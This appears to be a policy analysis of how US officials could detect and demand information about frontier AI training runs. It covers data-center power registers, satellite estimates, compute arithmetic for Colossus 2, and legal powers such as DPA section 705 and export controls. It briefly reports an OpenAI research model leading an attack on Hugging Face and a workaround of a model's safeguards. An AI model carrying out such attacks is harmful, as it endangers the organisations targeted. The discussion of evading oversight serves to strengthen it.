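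Congress has added a second source through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an infrastructure permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December. Part of the act concerns who pays for the grid, and Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that these pricing rules cover sites for training AI. The act also requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the power industry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report describes a federally approved rule requiring utilities in the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern United States, to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more.

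Grid requests give the earliest warning of a new cluster, but developers delay, shrink or cancel many of the projects. In October the Energy Department told federal regulators that continuously tracking these changes would help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). It would also help officials tell which clusters will exist next year and which may never be built.

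Texas has gone further than the federal government. Its grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data-center projects, and 95 percent of the projects responded. The individual answers are confidential, and only six projects had agreed to publish theirs by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks companies are worried about revealing exact locations, so it now asks for only the county instead.

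Utilities can also miss a very large site. In May 2026, Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had no utility power, so a register of utility customers would not have included it. Cleanview found that it ran on about 59 gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

### Satellite images

According to TechSpot, AI chips give off so much heat that companies put cooling equipment on roofs and around buildings, where analysts can count the units and fans in satellite images. Epoch AI uses those counts to estimate a site's power. When it knows the type and number of chips, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. It also searches permits and company announcements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its power estimates are within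 a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Satellite images help check companies' claims. Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but a satellite picture showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Images can also show a site months before its chips are running. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 data centers with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Smaller sites are harder to find, and the data center lists others compile from permits and news vary in accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

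### How quickly Colossus 2 could pass the old threshold

In August Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site's power for computing equipment at about 946 megawatts and its capacity at the equivalent of 1,112,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The real chips are newer and fewer. The two figures imply about 850 watts per H100-equivalent, including its share of the server. With the same speed and utilization as in the earlier worked example (10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 percent), the site would reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold of the revoked order, in less than three days:

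946,000,000 watts ÷ 850 watts ≈ 1,112,000 H100-equivalents

1,112,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4.4 × 10²⁰ × 86,400) ≈ 2.6 days

Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.6 |
| Utilization of 30 percent | 3.5 |
| Less precise 8-bit arithmetic, at about twice the speed | 1.3 |
| True power 1.4 times lower than estimated | 3.6 |
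| True power 1.4 times higher than estimated | 1.9 |
| Older chips that need 1,400 watts per H100-equivalent | 4.3 |
| Late-November capacity of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 2.0 |
| Only a quarter of the site | 10.4 |

If one run uses the whole site, it takes about 18 hours under the favorable assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, 50 percent utilization and the higher power), or about five days with 30 percent utilization and the lower power.

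The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 look very slow by comparison. The site could fit about 35 such runs into one quarter. If its owner decided on a run on 16 April, the day after a notification was due, the run could finish on 18 April, 88 days before the next notification. In practice, few companies would use a whole site for such a small run rather than a much larger one. Running all of Colossus 2 for 90 days would provide about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

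The shorter run could not be detected from an annual electricity figure. At full power for 2.6 days, the computing equipment would use about 59 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI finds that large AI sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. At 70 percent, Colossus 2 would use about 5,800 gigawatt-hours a year, so the run would account for about 1 percent of the total.

Annual figures also go out of date quickly. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, calculates that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record more than triples in a year.

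### From a site to a training run

Even with an accurate figure for Colossus 2, officials would not know who was training a model there. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. At the older Colossus 1, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. An official who assumed that a data center's owner trains the models there would attribute Anthropic's work to SpaceXAI.

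A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run small experiments in the afternoon, or divide them among several models. Subtracting customer use from a site's total electricity would therefore give officials only a rough estimate of the electricity used for training, because published estimates of the electricity per chatbot query range from 0.24 to three watt-hours, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026). At a billion queries a day, those estimates differ by nearly 2.8 gigawatt-hours a day. That is enough electricity for Colossus 2 to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations every three weeks, so officials could miss a reportable run.

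More frequent readings would help a little. In March 2026 Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office published a letter asking EIA for hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals. Customer traffic rises and falls over the day, while a large pre-training run draws power around the clock. But a company that runs experiments during its quiet hours would show nearly as steady a reading.

Developers can also split a run across several sites, which makes it look smaller at each one. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* calls Google the master of training across data centers. The practice may become more common because the largest runs could outgrow single sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run within two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million in early 2027.

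Officials can infer little about a training run from the size of a data center. Among OpenAI's 2026 models, neither the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face nor the large run that OpenAI kept on hold until 28 August has a published figure for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing capacity of about 1,019,000 H100s. If OpenAI had used the entire site for 90 days, it could have trained the research model with about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. But it might have used a small part of the site, or a different site. The research model could even have been an older model with more reinforcement learning, so the estimate gives officials a rough ceiling but no useful minimum.

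### Proposals for better physical evidence

A federal register of large AI sites would be the simplest improvement. Two bills from June 2026, H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, would create something close to one. The House bill would require every AI site above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency each year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). At 850 watts per H100-equivalent, a 50-megawatt site would need about seven weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the register would include any single site that could reach that total faster. The main objection is security, since thieves and saboteurs could also use a public list of sites. The bill would let companies withhold confidential commercial information, but as the response in Texas shows, many may count their location as confidential.

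The register would be much more useful if it named each site's main users as well as its owner. Officials would then not have to rely on Epoch AI to know that Anthropic uses Colossus 2. Owners would object to revealing their customers' plans, but letting them file confidentially with BIS would address most of that objection.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to make detailed electricity reporting to EIA mandatory. This would fix the problem of companies not responding, which ruined the early pilot. But EIA's confidentiality rules would still keep individual answers from CAISI unless Congress changed them, and if Congress did, companies might be less frank with EIA.

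Location checks would show where chips are. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message proves that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks for advanced chips sold abroad. The main objection is that any feature that lets outsiders query a chip could give hackers a way in. The checks would add little for runs inside the United States, where it is harder to find out what a chip is doing than where it is.

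Some researchers propose that chips save occasional records of a model's weights during training. An inspector could later check whether the records matched the run the company had declared. Of these proposals, only this one could confirm the size of a run, but it would require the most from companies. They would have to install the recording system on chips they already own and let inspectors examine their most valuable secrets. An inspector would also need a complete list of the company's chips, since the company could use any chips left off it for an undeclared run.

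## Legal powers the government could still use to demand information

No federal law specifically gives officials the right to demand information about AI training, such as a company's full list of chips, but several older laws let them demand information from companies for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), counts the Defense Production Act (DPA), export rules and emergency economic powers among the most promising. It also concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new statute.

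Officials have used some of these powers on AI developers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) sees signs that oversight increasingly happens through existing laws and informal coordination rather than AI legislation.

| Power | Who can use it | What it could obtain during a run | Known use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | The President, in practice mostly BIS | Reports, records, testimony, inspection of sites | Survey of January 2024 |
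| Export controls | BIS | Details needed to grant a license or enforce the rules | Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | The President, through agencies | Cloud companies' records on foreign customers | Rule proposed in 2024 |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Written answers to specific questions | Study of AI partnerships, begun in 2024 |
| Congressional investigation | Committees of either chamber | Documents and testimony | Senate inquiry into OpenAI, 2026 |
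| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Facts that matter to investors | No known demand about a training run |

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, official compilation, 2025) is the broadest of these powers. It lets the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. Those purposes include studying whether American industry can support the national defense.

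Executive Order 13603, signed in 2012, delegates this power to agency heads. The Commerce Department uses it through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys industries at the request of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others, according to the bureau's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*.

For a run in progress, BIS could ask how many chips the company is using, where they are, when it expects training to end, what tests of each checkpoint have found and who can copy the weights. It could also inspect the data center. Its right to test a checkpoint is less certain, because the Act covers the inspection of property and putting thousands of prompts to a model goes well beyond looking at it.

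Before BIS can ask for information, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no "Federal or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. From January 2027 New York will hold summaries of the risks of internal models, so a company might tell BIS to get them from New York. That answer would not work for the size or location of a training run, because no state collects those facts.

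Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but the executive who signs the refusal risks prison. Officials can also ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. A company that complies is not liable for damages that result from obeying, even if a court later strikes down the order.

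The revocation of Executive Order 14110 left all of this in place. In a 2025 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited section 705 and two older executive orders as its authority for mandatory industry surveys. It expected about 28,000 respondents a year, each spending about 11 hours on their response. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced another survey of about 500 organizations involved in 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. BIS could presumably send a similar survey to a dozen AI developers.

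### Is AI training a matter of defense production?

Critics of the 2023 order thought it misused the Act. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker from South Carolina asked of the reporting requirement, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The speaker also said that an emergency power should end with the emergency, and that AI is not going away. The attorneys general of 20 states had told the Commerce Secretary that the requirement lacked legal authority. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that because the order was mainly about gathering information, it stretched the Act beyond its text and history.

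Representative Jay Obernolte, who now sponsors the bill to codify CAISI, raised a similar objection with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in June 2024. He said that the country was not at war and that the Act was meant to secure supplies of munitions. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Raimondo replied with other examples of the Act's use, such as semiconductors. The foundation opposed the reporting requirement and thought she had avoided the question.

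The complaint about gathering information is weaker, since section 705 exists for that purpose. The connection to defense is harder to establish. The Act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. AI is not on the list, so the government would have to fit it under one of those headings. That would be fairly easy for a model that the Pentagon buys or that can break into a power company's network. The case would be much less obvious for a large run meant to produce a better shopping assistant, and officials might not know which kind of run they were dealing with until they asked.

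The frequency of reports matters too. A single survey of the leading developers resembles the industry studies that the Act mentions, while the quarterly reports BIS proposed in 2024 look more like permanent regulation of a civilian industry. But section 705 lets the President require "reports" and the keeping of records, with no limit on how often. The government would probably win a dispute over one well-defined survey, but its case for a standing duty to report every run above 10²⁶ operations would be less certain. No court is known to have ruled on either.

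### An expiry date of 11 December

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed those provisions for only months at a time. They lapsed in October and November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). That November, Congress extended them to 30 January 2026, and the annual defense law then extended them to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

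President Trump signed the next extension of the Defense Production Act on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending law. The Senate's draft moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026)), and American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the laws covered. The administration was still using the Act to direct money to energy projects in late October (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)). Section 705 therefore appears to have been in force at the start of December, with only days left before it expired.

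Another short extension is quite possible, because government funding expires on the same day. The House Financial Services Committee has also voted 41 to 0 to approve H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000. The bill would also set up a subcommittee of officials to study how technologies such as AI affect national defense. It had no companion bill in the Senate by August.

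If Congress lets the Act lapse, BIS might still be able to demand information until 11 December 2028, because section 705 gives the President that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company could argue that section 705 expires with the rest of the Act, since the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the permanent provisions, but this reading would make the two-year clause pointless. A stronger argument is that the information demanded must help to administer the Act, and after a lapse there would be little left to administer. The clause is probably sufficient for finishing a survey already under way, but a poor basis for starting a new one.

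### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The most relevant power was in Title I, which lets the President require companies to put defense orders first. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* explains that such orders are meant to ensure industry produces enough for a war or other emergency. Hegseth was demanding a product on his terms and did not ask how Anthropic had trained it.

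An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that whether such an order was lawful would depend entirely on what the government demanded. Powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are hard to apply to a dispute over a model's safeguards. Asking a developer where its cluster is would be a far smaller demand than making it supply a model without restrictions. An administration that considered demanding such a model would find it hard to argue that the Act doesn't allow it to ask for a cluster's location.

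The threat may still have made the Act's power to demand information harder to use. A company that has seen officials threaten to use the Act as punishment will have its lawyers read every BIS survey and answer only what it must.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company said the letter required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours.

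The government did not publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under a 2018 statute. These rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first proposing a rule. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

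The law fits some parts of this directive better than others. Model weights are clearly technology, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its users. A model's answers might also count as technology if they help someone build hacking tools. It is much more doubtful that using a model from abroad is itself an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

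The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could let the model be used as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

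Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. By September Anthropic had announced a successor, Mythos 5.1, for American organizations only. No court appears to have ruled on the directive. A challenge would have been difficult because the 2018 statute exempts most export decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, although constitutional claims would still be possible.

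According to Anthropic, the directive controlled who could use two finished models and did not require the company to report anything about their training. Officials can switch off a model within hours, but they still depend on someone to tell them when they should. In this case they acted on a tip, apparently from a company that both invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

### Could export rules require reports on training?

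The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue subpoenas and require books, records "and any other information" from people subject to the Act. But BIS can use these powers only to enforce an export control, so it would first need a control that applied to models in training.

A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 put the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the export control list. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The rule covered weights leaving the country, so a company that trained a model in Texas and kept it there would have had little reason to apply for a license.

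BIS could get more information by combining a control on weights with the deemed-export rule. It could require a license before foreign employees work with any checkpoint above the threshold. Nearly every frontier developer has foreign employees, so nearly all would have to contact BIS during a large run. BIS could then waive the license for companies that notified it of the run and described how they guarded the weights. Export rules already contain exceptions that a company can use only after notifying BIS.

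This would give the government useful notice without a new statute, but only by putting foreign researchers' jobs at risk. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could make it very hard for American companies to hire the foreign talent they depend on. A generous waiver would reduce that harm, but a researcher choosing between San Francisco and London might not trust it to last. A developer with no foreign employees could also still train in secret. Section 705 would let BIS ask the same questions more honestly, because it would not have to pretend that the training run was an export.

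### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared a national emergency require reports on transactions involving foreign interests. In January 2021, Trump used the act to order rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 called for the companies to also report when a foreigner used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

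In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule covering both customer identification and training reports, but it is not known to have issued a final version. The revocation removed the instruction about training reports but not Trump's own order on identification, so a final rule could still require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Officials could use those records to find a Chinese developer that rented American chips through a shell company.

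The government would learn nothing about an American developer renting the same chips. The 1977 statute applies only to transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so extending the rule to domestic customers would need another legal basis, which Congress could provide. Cloud companies would be a good source of information because they know the size of an order before the training run begins. But they would have to report on their own customers, and their records would not cover developers that use their own data centers.

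### The Federal Trade Commission

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to file annual or special reports and answer specific questions in writing, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It could ask the same companies which training runs they are planning and what their tests have found.

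An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The commission has not said whether it is asking about models still in training.

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency such as the FTC may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, provided the subject is within its authority and the demand is reasonably relevant and not too vague. Companies can object that the FTC protects consumers and competition, and that a training run affects neither before it produces a product. But a developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it during training may be deceiving its customers, which is well within the FTC's authority. The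 FTC would find it harder to defend questions about the strategic importance of a cluster.

Even good answers might not reach the people at CAISI who need them. The FTC can generally share confidential material with other law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes, but CAISI is not a law enforcement agency. Section 6(b) studies also take a long time. The commission published its staff report on the AI partnerships about a year after sending the orders, and a developer could have trained several models in that time.

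### Subpoenas from Congress

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony on any subject Congress could legislate on. With several frontier AI bills before Congress, a committee could easily show a legislative purpose for questions about training. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. A letter from a senator is only a request, but a company is more likely to answer if a subpoena could follow.

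Democrats will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, with at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, counting independents who side with them (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). Their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena information from both agencies and companies. Several Democrats wrote to the administration about CAISI and the voluntary framework in 2026, when they could only request answers.

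Unlike regulators, congressional committees can ask about anything, including matters that no single agency covers. But they are less careful with secrets. No statute stops a committee from publishing a trade secret, and a developer might refuse to give a committee a list of its security weaknesses even if it would give that list to BIS. Enforcement is also slow, because a committee has to go to court or ask the Justice Department, which answers to the President, to prosecute for contempt. A determined company could delay for longer than most training runs last.

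Information a committee obtains also stays in Congress unless the committee chooses to share it. The committee may have no one with the technical skill to understand a training log. CAISI could lend an evaluator to help, but the White House would have to agree.

### Securities law and whistleblowers

A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule could apply to the theft of an unreleased model's weights, which the state AI laws mostly don't cover, and a listed developer might have to tell the SEC and the public within about a week of discovering the theft. But a very large company could decide that the theft of one model was not material, and the US attorney general can delay disclosure for national security reasons.

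Privately held developers have no such duty. They still may not mislead investors, and the SEC can subpoena records to find out whether they did. A company that told investors its weights were secure, knowing they were not, could face an investigation. But because securities law is meant to protect investors, it gives officials no reason to ask about a dangerous training run that is going as investors were told.

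Employees may know about such a run long before any official does. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of large penalties that result from their information, and companies are not allowed to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. A separate 2016 law gives immunity from liability to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law.

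The last condition is a serious problem because a secret training run violates no federal law, so an engineer who told CAISI about one could not be sure of protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 by Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover reports of substantial dangers to public safety or national security even if nobody had broken the law. It does not appear to have passed. A federal duty to report large runs would also help, because hiding one would then be a violation and the existing protections would apply.

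### Knowing what to ask, and in time

Officials have to decide what to ask for before they can make any of these demands. As far as is publicly known, no official in early July 2026 knew about the research model that later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. BIS could have subpoenaed OpenAI's test records that week, but it had no reason to. A demand for information on "all models in training" would avoid this problem, and section 705 probably allows it. But it would also cover hundreds of small experiments unless officials set a threshold, and choosing one would reopen the arguments over 10²⁶ operations.

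Demands also take time. Commerce sent its 2024 survey 88 days after President Biden signed the order, and gave companies another 30 days to answer. That is 118 days in all, while the run in the earlier worked example lasts 90. With questions ready in advance, officials could do better:

- day 20: they hear that a run is under way;
- day 34: they have defined the scope of the inquiry and sent the questions;
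- day 64: the company's answers are due;
- day 92: a court rules on the company's objections, if it takes only four weeks.

A cooperative company would thus answer BIS with 26 days of training left, while one that objected would finish its run before answering. This delay is the best practical argument for requiring regular reports instead of making individual demands, because officials can settle the legal disputes before any particular run begins.

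### Trade secrets, free speech and major questions

Trade secrecy is a weaker defense against government demands for information than companies sometimes suggest. The government may generally collect trade secrets if it has the legal power and keeps them confidential. Companies have a much stronger case against later disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to compensate a company if it breaks a promise to keep the company's trade secrets confidential. BIS therefore needs good security and a clear rule on which other agencies may see the information it collects.

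The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A private report to BIS on chips and dates is very different, because it contains facts and does not require anyone to publish an opinion. But a demand for information can violate the First Amendment even if the information stays confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for confidential lists of charities' donors, in a case brought by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which also objected to Raimondo's reporting rule. Questions about how a developer trains its model to discuss politics would carry the most legal risk.

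The major questions doctrine could be a greater obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In a hypothetical scenario published by the National Defense University (NDU Press, 2025), a President uses the DPA to mobilize industry for war, the big defense contractors sue, and their lawsuits survive the government's first attempts to have them dismissed. Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

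Section 705 of the Defense Production Act expressly permits the government to ask a factory how many missiles it can make, which is a much smaller claim of power than ordering it to make them. A survey that takes a few rich companies 11 hours each also has little economic significance. The major questions doctrine would be a real threat to a rule that used reports to control training, for example by forbidding a company to continue until BIS was satisfied with its answers. It is also a greater threat to the export-control theory than to the survey, because the government relied on a statute about exports to take a model away from Americans.

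### The no-licensing clause

Under a clause in Executive Order 14409, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause does not forbid anything that another law allows, though a company might still cite it against a reporting requirement. In its directive to Anthropic, Commerce used a different law to impose what amounted to a license requirement on two models.

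A reporting requirement differs from a licensing requirement because a company that must notify BIS of a training run can still start it without BIS's approval. That distinction would disappear if the company had to wait 30 days after giving notice, because the wait would look a lot like preclearance.

The clause matters more as a statement of what the President wants than for its legal effect. BIS officials are unlikely to send developers a compulsory survey while the White House promises a voluntary system, even if their legal position is strong. If the President changed his mind, he could direct them to send one without amending the June order, as long as section 705 was still in force.
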